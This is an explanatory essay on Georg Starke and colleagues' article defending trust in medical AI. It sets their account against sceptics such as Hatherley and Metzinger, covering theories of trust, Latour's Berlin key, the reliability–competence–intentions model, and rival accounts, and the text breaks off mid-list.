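# Georg Starke's "Intentional machines: A defence of trust in medical artificial intelligence"

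## Why do some philosophers say that medical AI cannot be trusted?

*Intentional machines: A defence of trust in medical artificial intelligence* is a philosophical article by Georg Starke, Rik van den Brule, Bernice Elger and Pim Haselager. It is about medical AI, meaning software, usually built with machine learning, that helps with diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decisions. *Bioethics* published it online in June 2021 and in print in February 2022 (volume 36, issue 2, pages 154–161), in a special issue on the promises and challenges of medical AI. Starke and his colleagues hold that people can trust such software, and not merely rely on it, because it carries human intentions. In their view, whether a particular system deserves trust depends on its reliability, its competence and the intentions in it. This account is based on the article's abstract, Starke's later summaries and passages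 that other authors quote.

"Intentional machines" responds to two objections. The first is that trusting AI is conceptually confused. On this view, a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, so people who say they trust one are misdescribing their own attitude. The second is that trusting AI is dangerous, especially in medicine, where the stakes are routinely high, so people should not do it. Neither objection entails the other. For example, someone could think that trusting a machine makes sense but is reckless.

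Much of the debate goes back to April 2019, when the European Commission presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at Mainz and one of the 52 experts who worked on the guidelines, promptly attacked them in an op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). Ethics washing means using ethical language to make a product or policy look acceptable without making it so. In the version that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, Metzinger calls the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still considers the guidelines the best text on the subject in the world.

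Mark Ryan, a philosopher in Stockholm, later made a longer argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He took the expert group to be recommending a relationship of trust with AI, and he tested that recommendation against three kinds of definition of trust. AI fails the affective definitions because it has no emotions, and it fails the normative ones because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. It satisfies the rational definitions, but Ryan argues that these describe reliance rather than trust.

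### Trust and reliance

Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that they will perform as needed. People rely on chairs, bus timetables and the weather. Most philosophers who write about trust think that it is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that something is. Trustworthiness is whatever about a person or system justifies trusting them.

The standard illustration comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which shaped much of the modern discussion. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could set their day by his walks. If he overslept, Baier writes, the neighbours might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They had been using him as a clock, and their plans played no part in his reasons for walking.

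Baier's wording is milder than the version that later circulated. She says that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", but according to a later paper, *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most of the literature ignores the second half and treats every breach of trust as a betrayal. The difference matters for machines because betrayal is a grave accusation, and it is harder to show that software can betray a patient than that it can let the patient down.

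### What the extra ingredient would ask of a machine

Baier argues that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us, rather than on their habits, their fears or motives that have nothing to do with us. Her example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers who no longer trust the people around them may still buy there, because they rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's love of profit to keep him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only so far as they also believe he wants them unharmed. On this view, an accurate diagnostic program is like Kant, whose neighbours could rely on his regular habits without trusting him. A hospital may sensibly plan around the program's record, but that record is only a dependable habit. To be trusted, the program would need some attitude towards the patient. Baier allows that "minimal good will" may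 be enough, but software with no attitudes does not have even that.

In the same paper, Baier also analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person gives another something valuable to look after and some discretion over how to do it. This account leaves more room for trust in machines, since a clinic can hand a judgement about a scan to a program. But if Baier is right about goodwill, the program cannot look after the patient's interests with the goodwill that trust requires.

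Karen Jones, who developed the goodwill view in 1996, also required that the person one trusts be moved by the thought that one is counting on them. She limited trust to things that have wills, but interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. As quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she writes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", while machinery can only be relied on. The goodwill tradition therefore excludes only those artificial things that are mere machinery, and a sceptic about medical AI has to add that present systems belong in that category.

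The political theorist Russell Hardin thinks trust depends on a particular kind of self-interest. His book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) explains trust as "encapsulated interest", a definition reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust. On this account, I trust you because you value continuing our relationship and therefore count my interests among your own. A machine could meet this condition only if it had interests, and in particular if it stood to lose something when the patient went elsewhere. Hardin considered a case much like medical AI, a "fully programmed automaton" built to discover and serve his interests, and said that he might come to rely on it heavily but would not trust it. The automaton would serve his interests, but not because they are his. Hardin is reporting how he would use the word (he says "in our usual sense") more than arguing for that use, so the passage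 gives little reason to change their minds to readers who would say they trusted the automaton.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to trust, coming to believe* (1994) shifted attention from the trusted party to the person who trusts. It proposed that to trust people is to rely on them from a "participant stance", the stance we take towards those we deal with as persons. When we take this stance, we are ready to feel betrayed if they fail us and grateful if they come through. A driver whose car breaks down may be furious, but would be making some sort of mistake to feel betrayed by it. Because the stance is an attitude of the person who trusts, a patient can take it towards a computer. Holton's account bears on machines through the further question of whether betrayal and gratitude are fitting responses to something that never committed to anything and could not have cared.

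Ordinary speech poses a problem for the sceptics, because people say quite literally that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's rusty one. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to critics of a rival theory, points out that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and machines cannot betray, then these speakers are wrong about their own attitudes, and their mistake needs explaining. One possible explanation is that "trust" has two senses. Paul Faulkner, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that things will turn out well, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. If predictive trust counts as trust, people can trust medical AI, but they can trust a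 thermometer in the same sense, so the dispute worth having is about affective trust.

Katherine Hawley dropped motives from the account. On her 2014 definition, which Jonathan Tallant quotes in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), you trust a person with a task when you think she is committed to it and you rely on her to meet that commitment. You distrust her when you think she is committed but do not rely on her to follow through. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no grounds for complaint if one day there are none. You would have grounds if the two of you had agreed to share lunch that day. Hawley also describes two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that no rules apply. Neither has made a commitment to spare the other, so neither trust nor distrust is appropriate,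 however confidently each predicts what the other will do.

Hawley used "commitment" very broadly. A commitment can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and it can come with a role. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who has no commitment to supplying opioids. The doctor does not deserve a patient's distrust for suggesting another treatment, but would deserve it if they stopped working in the interests of the patient's health.

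Unlike Baier's account, this commitment account doesn't require goodwill, but it still seems to rule out trust in medical AI. A hospital gives its diagnostic system a role, but having a role is not enough to have a commitment. People give shelves a role too, and Hawley denies that a shelf has any commitment to holding up the books. The system would have to be able to owe it to someone to do its job, and it is hard to see what that could mean for a classifier that reads retinal photographs.

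Criticism of Hawley has so far not removed this obstacle. Tallant imagines a traveller who accepts one friend's offer to water her plants and declines another's, only because the first friend needs the distraction. She is not relying on the second friend, and Hawley's definition wrongly implies that she distrusts that friend. Tallant changes the part of the definition about reliance but keeps the belief in a commitment. A different weakness could matter more. Kelsall (2022) notes that Hawley herself acknowledged that accounts that leave out motives seem ill-equipped to explain why trustworthiness is more than reliability. Kelsall thinks this criticism rests on a mistake. If it were sound, though, the commitment account could not give the sceptics the sharp line they need between trustworthy people and reliable machines.

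### Hatherley's argument

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, applies several of these theories to clinical practice. Its argument that medical AI cannot be trusted is easy to follow and to test.

Joshua Hatherley argues that AI could threaten the trust between patients and doctors. Patients are sick and vulnerable, and a doctor's power over them brings a duty to use it for their benefit. Patients who trust their doctors are also more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive facts and keep to treatment. If AI comes to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, Hatherley expects that they will have an obligation to defer to it, rather than interpret its output as they would a stethoscope's readings, and patients will in effect depend on the machine. As evidence that this was under way in 2020, he cited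 a review that found deep learning matched clinicians on certain diagnostic tasks. He acknowledged that this evidence was thin, since only 14 of the 31,587 articles returned by the reviewers' search compared people and machines on the same test data.

Hatherley argues that patients cannot simply move their trust from the doctor to the machine, because trust involves more than accuracy and predictability. Two cases illustrate this. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan relies on her doing so again. Brendan, who has a chronic illness and is in unusual pain, goes to Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on, even though Jane is very predictable.

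The missing element in Stan's case might be the right motives, and Hatherley cites Hardin, Baier and Jones on this point. Jane does not leave at nine for Stan's benefit, whereas Dr Smith acts for Brendan's. An AI system has no motivation of any kind, so it has no goodwill towards the patient and no interests that could encapsulate the patient's.

A second group of theories distinguishes trust from reliance by obligation. I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. Hatherley adds that trusting someone gives them an obligation to do it, or at least to make a genuine attempt. He admits exceptions, such as a patient who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out wisdom teeth. But clinicians normally acquire a duty to do what patients have entrusted to them, and anyone who has a duty can be blamed for neglecting it. If an AI system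 misdiagnoses a patient who then dies an avoidable death, blaming the system would be misguided. People would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. In his view, saying that we trust AI is like saying that we trust the sun to rise in the east. He calls the European project of trustworthy AI valuable but misconceived, and would rename its goal "reliable AI".

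The motives half of Hatherley's argument depends on the theories of trust behind it, and he does not discuss Hawley, who rejects motives as the test. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. The obligations half seems to depend less on the choice of theory, because Hawley's commitments and Hatherley's duties must both belong to someone whom others can hold to account. However, the dermatologist case suggests that Hatherley has the order of trust and duty wrong. Trust does not create the duty there, and any duty that exists seems to come from the doctor's role, before the patient trusted anyone.

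A footnote further limits Hatherley's argument to trust between persons, setting aside the social trust people place in hospitals or in medicine as an institution. Yet when he asks who is to blame for the fatal misdiagnosis, he includes the hospital and the people who designed and supervised the system. All of these have motives or duties, and the two deficits he finds in the machine are deficits only if one considers it separately from them, which Starke and his co-authors refuse to do.

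### From confusion to danger

If the sceptics are right that AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, then talking as if we could trust it may do harm. Hatherley worries that patients will come to depend on something that owes them nothing instead of someone who owes them care. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) adds that talk of trustworthy machines invites people to assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it, which would suit manufacturers who want to avoid responsibility themselves. Metzinger's complaint about ethics washing is a related concern. In a later paper, *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Marcello Ienca name category error and ethics washing as the sceptics' two concerns about trust.

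Sceptics can still explain what a patient means by "I trust the AI". *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats the remark as a metaphor for trust in the people who designed the tool or who use it, and who are accountable for it.

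## How does the article argue that a machine can be trusted?

Starke and his colleagues take a patient who says "I trust the AI" more literally than critics who call such talk conceptually confused. In response to those critics, they appeal to how people already use the word "trust", to the French philosopher Bruno Latour's account of what technical objects do, and to people's trust in those who build and regulate machines. Hatherley, whose 2020 article was among those they argued against, has since replied to them in his doctoral thesis.

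In the closing discussion of his doctoral thesis, Starke sums up the argument. He says trust in medical machine learning is defensible if we respect how people actually use the word "trust" and don't define it in a way that presupposes an "insurmountable difference" between human and non-human actors. Meeting both conditions would remove an obstacle to trusting machines, but it would not by itself show that anyone's attitude to a machine amounts to trust.

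### Ordinary use

People say they trust bridges, cars, local governments and health systems. Starke and his colleagues follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that a word's meaning usually depends on how people use it. If that is right, "trust" already covers much more than relationships between people, and a philosopher who restricts it to those relationships is proposing a new, narrower meaning.

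Hatherley replies that if meaning simply follows use, a mistake stops being a mistake once enough people make it. For example, many people say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they mean envious. Jealousy is the fear that someone will take what you have, and envy is the desire for what someone else has. The two emotions remain different however often people mix up the words. Hatherley thinks people who talk about trusting software confuse trust with reliance in the same way.

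The warning is fair, but the example is weak. People call envy "jealousy", but hardly anyone would call a husband envious because he fears losing his wife to a rival. People still use the two words differently, and a follower of Wittgenstein could discover the difference by looking at more examples. Looking at how people use "trust" does not favour Hatherley either. A nurse may rely on an old infusion pump because the ward has no other, yet not trust it. If trusting a machine were just relying on it, her attitude would be contradictory, and it plainly isn't.

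The nurse, though, lacks confidence that the pump will work; she does not suspect it of ill will. So ordinary usage does support Starke and his colleagues' view that trust in machines can be more than bare reliance, but this trust looks like Faulkner's predictive trust. Some doctors seem to mean this kind of trust. For *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people, most of whom build or work with software that helps to diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces. One of them would trust such a program once somebody had shown that it worked, "much like I would trust a new cardiovascular drug" after a good trial, and nobody supposes that a drug owes the patient anything.

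Institutions are a better example for Starke's side than bridges, but they prove less about machines. A government makes promises, and citizens can hold it to them. Jones, who restricted trust to things with wills, included government bodies. Trust therefore extends beyond individual people, but this doesn't settle whether a diagnostic program is more like a government or a bridge.

Hatherley cannot dismiss usage altogether either, because he relies on it himself. He justifies starting from trust between people by appealing to prototype theory, which holds that people decide whether something falls under a concept by comparing it with the concept's best examples. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found early support for the theory in 1981, when they studied which stories people classify as lies. Deceiving your spouse to hide an affair is a central case of lying, while deceiving them to arrange a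 surprise birthday party is a marginal one. Hatherley thinks trust has the same structure, with trust in partners, friends and colleagues at the centre, and trust in animals, institutions and objects further out.

Prototype theory also lets us extend concepts to new cases. Hatherley concedes that we could extend "trust" to medical AI in this way, but argues that we should not, because the resemblance to trust between people is too slight and the word "reliance" already describes the relationship. His objection is much more modest than Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense". The dispute then depends on how closely a program resembles somebody we trust.

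### The Berlin key

Starke and his colleagues use the example of a door key to argue for a resemblance. In *The Berlin Key or How to Do Words with Things*, Latour (1991) imagines an archaeologist puzzling over a real type of key used in Berlin apartment buildings. It has two identical bits (the toothed parts that move the bolt), one at each end. The English text, which appears in Graves-Brown's collection *Matter, Materiality and Modern Culture*, follows the archaeologist as she tries to enter the building at night.

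She puts the key in from the street and gives it three quarters of a turn. The bolt slides back and the door opens, but the key will not come out. If she turns it back, she can remove it, but the door is locked and she is still outside. She has to push the key through the lock to the other side, walk in, close the door and lock it from the courtyard before she can take the key out. In the morning the concierge, who has a differently shaped key, resets the lock so that the tenants cannot bolt the door during the day.

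We can call a human aim a mediated intention when people have built it into a technical object and it shapes what the object's users do. For example, a landlord who wants the street door locked at night can use a lock that holds a tenant's key until she has locked the door. Tenants may forget or ignore a notice, but they are less likely to go upstairs without their keys, so the tenant locks the door whether or not she remembers or cares what the landlord wants. Protocolized's *The Double-key*, a newsletter summary of the essay, gives the rule built into the key as "Lock the door behind you during the night, and never during the day".

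When Starke rejects a sharp line between human and non-human actors, he cites Latour's *On Technical Mediation* (1994), which Latour later reworked as *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*. In the chapter, Latour gives another example, in which the engineers of a university campus install a speed bump. Drivers who would not slow down for the students' sake now slow down to protect their suspension. The speed bump continues to slow cars as the engineers wanted, long after the engineers have left.

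The same thing happens with medical software. Suppose a hospital sets a screening program to flag anything remotely suspicious. The setting reflects somebody's judgement that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, and a radiologist who works through the flagged scans is acting on that judgement even if she has never thought about it. Starke and his colleagues argue that if objects can take part in human action like this, the fact that medical AI is not human is no longer, on its own, a convincing reason to say we cannot trust it.

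Hatherley answers that his objection was different. He had argued that a medical AI system cannot be motivated by concern for anyone's well-being or have obligations to anyone. Taking an active part in shaping what people do does not give it that concern or those obligations. The Berlin key gets tenants to lock the door, but it has no concern for their safety and does not wrong them if it breaks.

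Hatherley seems right about this, and the example of the key, if anything, weakens the opposing case. A landlord who could trust the tenants to lock up would not need it. The key also serves the landlord's aim, which a tenant may not share. According to Protocolized, a tenant who filed the lip off an ordinary key would in effect have a master key. Since an object can be designed to serve an aim that conflicts with its user's, it makes sense to ask whose aims a medical program serves, and Starke and his colleagues include intentions among the things to assess. But even if a program serves good aims, our attitude to it need not be trust.

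Relying on Latour is also riskier than it first appears. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he says that purpose and intentionality may not belong to objects, but he adds that "they are not properties of humans either". He thinks that they belong to institutions, in which people and equipment act together. In his example, it is airlines that fly, not Boeing 747s. If we apply this to a hospital, intentions belong to the whole arrangement of staff, software, suppliers and regulators, rather than to the program or the programmer.

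Patients can trust an arrangement like that, and Hawley's commitment account could allow it, since hospitals take on commitments. But the patients would then be trusting a hospital that uses the program. The program would be part of what they trust, as a surgeon's instruments are, but they would not trust it separately. It is unclear from the passages that other authors quote whether Starke and his colleagues accept this part of Latour's view.

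### Trusting the people behind the system

The article's less ambitious argument is that trust in AI depends, in an "indirect, weaker sense", on the intentions of the people who develop the system or control its quality. We may trust a system because we trust its developers and regulators, so this argument does not require the program to be an agent. Starke and his colleagues add that even in this "very limited sense" it may be plausible to describe someone's attitude to medical AI as trusting.

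Hallowell and colleagues quote this passage with the word "indirect", while Hatherley quotes it with "direct". "Indirect" fits the context, because the same sentence later mentions "indirect trust in the humans related to the technology". In his thesis, Starke credits the distinction between direct and indirect trust to Mark Coeckelbergh, who drew it for robots. Trusting a cleaning robot directly means expecting it to clean, while trusting it indirectly means trusting its designers to have done a good job and its users to put it to good use.

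Hallowell and colleagues accept the idea and apply it to a bridge. When we say we trust a bridge to bear our weight, we are indirectly trusting its designers or builders to have given it the right features. They think this may be enough to say that we have a trusting attitude towards the technology itself.

Hatherley objects that intentions do not pass from people into the things they make. A carpenter may build a dining table to impress the family, but the table has no intention of impressing anybody. Similarly, developers may build a diagnostic program because they care about patients, but this doesn't make the program care. On this view, users can trust the developers but merely rely on the program.

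Comparing the table with the Berlin key is slightly unfair. The carpenter made the table to impress the family, and nothing about the table need show this. The parts of the key are there to get the door locked, and the archaeologist could work that out by experimenting with the lock. So the intention in an object could mean either the maker's motive for making it or the purpose that explains how it works. Hatherley shows that the motive isn't passed on to the object, but purposes do seem to be in objects in some sense, even in tables, which are for putting plates on. The problem for Starke and his colleagues is that Baier's goodwill is a motive. A program can have the purpose of finding tumours early, and its makers may have given it that purpose out of concern for patients, but the program doesn't acquire their concern.

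The wording of the article's passage also supports Hatherley, since indirect trust "in the humans" is trust in humans. A sceptic about trust in machines could also accept Philip Nickel's similar account in *Trust in engineering*, in which we rely directly on artefacts and indirectly trust the engineers who "stand behind" them.

To get further, Starke's side needs a case that "trust in the people, plus reliance on the machine" fails to describe. One way to look for such a case is to separate the two attitudes. Suppose a paediatrician completely trusts a development team but will not use its new program, because the team trained it on scans of adults. A colleague distrusts another company but uses its program, because independent testers she trusts have checked it. So trusting a system is not the same as trusting its developers. But Hatherley can still say that the first doctor trusts the team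 without relying on its program, and that the second trusts the testers and relies on the program they checked.

However, his description leaves out that the second doctor relies on the program because she trusts the testers. Stan the burglar has no such reason for relying on Jane to leave the house, and neither did the neighbours who set their clocks by Kant. If Jane stays at home one Monday, Stan has predicted wrongly but has no complaint, whereas the testers have let the doctor down if the program fails because they were careless. "Mere reliance" is therefore a poor name for her attitude to the program, even if "trust" is too strong. Indirect trust seems to be a real attitude between the two.

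Whether we call this indirect trust "trust in the system" is then partly a question about words, though Hatherley shares the worry that talk of trusting machines lets the people responsible for them avoid blame. For this objection to succeed, he would have to show that it also applies to people who use the phrase in the indirect sense. A doctor who says "I trust this program because I trust the people who tested it" has already identified the people to blame.

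### Which accounts of trust does this satisfy?

Predictive trust is the easiest case, since anyone who relies on a program and believes that things will turn out well already has it. The goodwill account is the hardest. Baier requires goodwill towards the person who trusts, and even well-meaning developers have probably never heard of the patient. They might still have minimal goodwill towards anyone who needs a diagnosis, which may be enough for the patient to trust them, but that doesn't give the program any goodwill. Hardin's account raises a similar problem. A company that wants to keep a hospital as a customer has a reason to take the hospital's interests to heart, but the patient whose scan it reads may not be a customer.

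The commitment account suits indirect trust better. A manufacturer can commit itself to supplying a program that finds a certain disease, and the hospital can rely on the manufacturer to keep that commitment through the program. Hawley's definition does not require a particular motive, so it does not matter that the manufacturer is mostly interested in money. But the commitment is the manufacturer's, so on this definition the hospital trusts the manufacturer, not the program.

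Discretionary trust, which Nickel proposed for medical AI in 2022, comes closest to what Starke and his colleagues need. On this account, to trust someone or something is to give them discretion over a matter of value, expecting that they will use it well and that they ought to. A clinic can give a program discretion over which scans a radiologist sees first. Mediated intentions help to explain why the clinic can expect that the program ought to sort them well, since people designed it for that purpose and invited the clinic to use it. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that international experts agreed on a similar minimal definition, in which trust means giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. But they also agreed that trust leaves people vulnerable to betrayal, which again raises the question of who could have betrayed them.

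### A program that does something nobody intended

The Berlin key is also a favourable example because its makers knew what the shape of every part was for. The developers of a machine-learning system choose the data and the task, but the system learns its own way of telling the cases apart. A data scientist told Hallowell and colleagues that the software can report that two faces match, but cannot identify the nose "in a concrete way" as the reason. Hallowell and colleagues themselves find it unclear how a system's intentions interact with those of its designers.

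A classifier can learn a shortcut that its developers did not intend. Suppose developers who sincerely want to help sick children train one to recognise a rare syndrome from photographs. Most of their pictures of affected children come from one specialist clinic, which photographs everybody against a blue wall, and most of the other pictures come from elsewhere. The classifier learns to detect the wall. It scores very well on test pictures from the same sources, but misses many affected children when a hospital with white walls starts using it. It is unclear whose intention this classifier carries.

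The landlord's intention explains why the tenant cannot get the key out, but the developers' intention does not explain the classifier's answers in the same way. It explains why the classifier exists and why the developers trained it on those photographs, but they never intended anyone to diagnose children by the colour of a wall.

Latour can describe what happened more easily than Starke and his colleagues can. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he argues that a person and a tool together can acquire a goal that neither had separately. For example, someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun. In a published conversation with Cuntz and Engell, he contrasts an intermediary, which transmits something exactly, with a mediator, which interrupts, changes and diverts it. Indirect trust would be safest if software were an intermediary that delivered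 the developers' good intentions unaltered, but the classifier is a mediator. Still, it would be strange to say that the hospital and the classifier have acquired the goal of looking for blue walls, since nobody in the hospital pursues or would defend that goal.

A defender of Starke's view could reply that looking for a blue wall is a good way to sort photographs by where they were taken, and counts as a mistake only because the developers wanted the program to find a syndrome. So we still judge the program by their intention, even though that intention does not control what the program does. This is enough to support the "ought" in discretionary trust, and to explain why the parents of a child whose syndrome the program missed could complain of more than bad luck.

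The parents could reasonably complain that somebody should have tried the program on photographs from a second hospital before anyone used it on their child, but not that the developers meant badly. Starke and his colleagues tie indirect trust to the people who control a system's quality as well as to those who develop it, and in this case the work of quality control matters most. A developer's good intentions are a reason to expect an honest attempt, but somebody has to test the program to find out whether it does what the developer intended.

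## What does the three-part model of trust add?

If good intentions do not guarantee that a program works, a clinician has to check more than the people behind it. Starke and his co-authors propose three things to check, which Starke and Ienca (2022) restate in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*. Reliability is whether a system works under the conditions specified for it. Competence is how well it does a particular task. Intentions are the aims that developers have built into the system, and the check is whether they are compatible with the user's own. Starke and Ienca put "intentions" in quotation marks, so they are probably not crediting the program with a mind.

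Reliability and competence are easy to confuse. If a seller promises that a program can read images from two makes of scanner, but it produces nonsense on one of them, the program is unreliable, however well it does on the other. A program that consistently misses a third of tumours on every scanner is reliable but not very competent.

Researchers had divided trustworthiness into parts before Starke did. According to *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, an influential framework in organisational research divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity, and a meta-analysis of 132 studies supported this approach. A model from cognitive science uses competence, predictability and willingness. Starke's list is very close to this one, and differs mainly in having intentions where the earlier lists have benevolence or willingness. Benevolence means being willing to act in the interest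 of the person who trusts, and willingness means being committed to doing the task. Software is neither benevolent nor committed, but it can carry mediated intentions, which users can compare with their own.

A good result on all three dimensions does not guarantee trust. According to Hallowell and colleagues' account of the article, the decision also depends on how willing someone is to trust, how they perceive the other party, their past experience and what the task involves. Two radiologists could agree about a program's reliability, competence and intentions, yet only one might trust it, perhaps because the other once had problems with a similar product.

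### Dennett's three stances

Starke and Ienca say the model draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three stances, or strategies for predicting what something will do. Dennett (1971) explains them in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer.

From the physical stance, we predict the chess computer's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. Nobody could work out a whole game this way in practice, but it is how we know that an unplugged computer will not respond. From the design stance, we predict its behaviour from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. Someone who knows the program can find the next move by following its instructions. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as if it had goals and information, and predict that it will make the most rational move. A player who expects it to protect its queen is taking this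 stance. The prediction can fail if the program plays badly, just as a design-stance prediction can fail if the machine breaks down.

Dennett thinks the choice between stances is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Taking the intentional stance doesn't require the computer to have real beliefs or desires. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Doctors who use opaque classifiers are in a similar position.

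The three stances would not pair well with the three dimensions of trust, and Starke and Ienca do not pair them. For example, we usually take the design stance when we expect a program to work under specified conditions, but we need the physical stance to predict a breakdown. Dennett says that we can take the intentional stance regardless of where a system came from, whereas the third dimension concerns what its developers built into it. A hospital has good reason to ask who wrote its diagnostic software and what they wanted, even though a chess player does not need to know who wrote a chess program.

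The intentional stance can still help the hospital find out. Staff can treat the program as if it had a goal, and ask which goal best predicts what it does. If "send as many patients as possible for tests" predicts its behaviour better than "find cancers without needless tests", they should look into how the seller makes money.

### What accuracy figures leave out

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to screen 10,000 patients for cancer, of whom 100 have it and 9,900 do not. The classifier gives each patient a score and refers those above a threshold for further tests. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom it correctly clears, is 85%. The hospital pays the seller for each referral, and the seller lowers the threshold in an update, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 70%.

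| | Original threshold | Seller's threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found | 90 | 95 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 2,970 |
| All referrals | 1,575 | 3,065 |
| Share of referrals with cancer | 5.7% | 3.1% |

The seller's income almost doubles. Only five of the 1,490 additional patients the program refers have cancer (about 0.3%), so these patients are less likely to have cancer than people picked at random from the original 10,000. But the new threshold finds five cancers that the old one missed, with 297 more false alarms for each, so it is not obviously wrong.

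The program may be as reliable as before, since it still does what its specification says. The accuracy figures show how often it is right and wrong at each threshold, but not which threshold is better. A cautious hospital could have chosen the seller's threshold for its patients' sake, and the figures would have been identical. To assess the program's intentions, the clinicians have to find out who decided that five cancers were worth 1,485 false alarms, what that person stood to gain, and whether they would have made the same choice themselves. The answers also matter for the next update, because a cautious hospital would stop lowering the threshold once the extra tests did more harm than good, while a seller who earns money from every referral has a reason to continue.

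Whether a program's error rates are acceptable depends on what it is used for. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes software for chest X-rays that had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of only 36.4% in a test on about 10,000 scans from Finland. This specificity is far lower than the invented classifier's. However, the software writes the reports for scans it classes as normal and passes the rest to radiologists, so a false alarm means only that a radiologist reads a scan they would have read without the software. The same figures would be alarming in a program that decided who should have a biopsy.

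Another case in the same paper is harder for the model. American hospitals used software from the health company Optum to pick out patients who needed extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care, and gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. Nobody intended this. If the third dimension concerns the developers' intentions, the software seems to pass, because the developers and hospitals both wanted to help the patients in greatest need. It fails only if we look at the software's own aim, which was to predict spending.

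That second reading is more useful, but it means nobody can judge competence separately from intentions. The software may have predicted costs quite well, but it was plainly bad at predicting need, so the hospitals had to establish which task it was doing before asking how well it did it.

It also matters whose aims count. Starke and Ienca speak of the "AI user". Suppose the hospital in the invented example earns money from every follow-up test. If the hospital is the user, the program satisfies the third dimension because the seller's aims suit the hospital, even though patients undergo needless tests. Starke and Ienca may mean "user" to cover patients too, since their examples include patients deciding whether to trust a system. The term should cover patients, even those who never touch the software.

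### Three rival accounts

In his doctoral thesis, Starke compares the model with three other accounts of trust in medical AI from around the same time. He claims that his model combines their benefits.

Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021), in *A Leap of Faith*, argue that both supporters and critics of trustworthy AI misunderstand trust. They hold that people grant trust through leaps of faith, so it stays fragile and no formula can reliably produce it. They also see value in distrust, since people who distrust a technology can refuse it or limit its power. Starke agrees that appealing only to abstract demands such as fairness or transparency makes a framework too simple. But he objects that the paper largely skips the technical details of opacity, robustness and accuracy, and that treating trust as a leap people either make or don't could prevent a finer analysis.

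This objection seems only partly right. Clinicians can assess a program thoroughly and still have to decide whether to use it, and Starke says that his own model requires such a decision. For instance, after the hospital has tested its cancer classifier, it may still not know what the seller will change in the next update. The model can help the hospital see how much it would have to take on trust, but it does not remove the need to do so.

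Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò describe three layers of trust. In simple trust, a doctor is willing to rely on a program without seeking or processing further information about what it can do. In reflective trust, the doctor relies on it after assessing it. In paradigmatic trust, which combines the two, the doctor stops checking because earlier checks turned out well. Starke finds this a compelling description of how people deal with AI, but he worries that it may give limited ethical guidance, since someone can have simple trust in a program whether or not it is trustworthy. He acknowledges in a footnote that Ferrario and Loi have since said people should avoid unwarranted trust.

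Hatherley objects that simple trust is no different from reliance. Suppose Stan, the burglar who watched Jane leave her house every Monday, decides he has seen enough and stops watching. On Ferrario's account he now trusts Jane to be out, but nothing has changed except that he is making less effort. Hatherley adds that Ferrario and his colleagues give no independent reason for using the absence of monitoring to distinguish trust from reliance.

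The burglar is a good counterexample to defining trust as simple trust, but monitoring still matters. A doctor who must recheck every scan saves little time by using a program, so Ferrario and his colleagues have described something that hospitals want, whether or not we call it trust. The hospital in the invented example is also most at risk when its trust is paradigmatic. If its staff stop checking after a good first year, they may not notice that the seller has changed the threshold.

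The third account is closest to Starke's. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, on which people can be justified in trusting an opaque program without seeing how it reaches its answers. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, which test whether the developers built the program correctly and whether its results match reality
- robustness analysis, which tests whether its results hold up when conditions change
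- its history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

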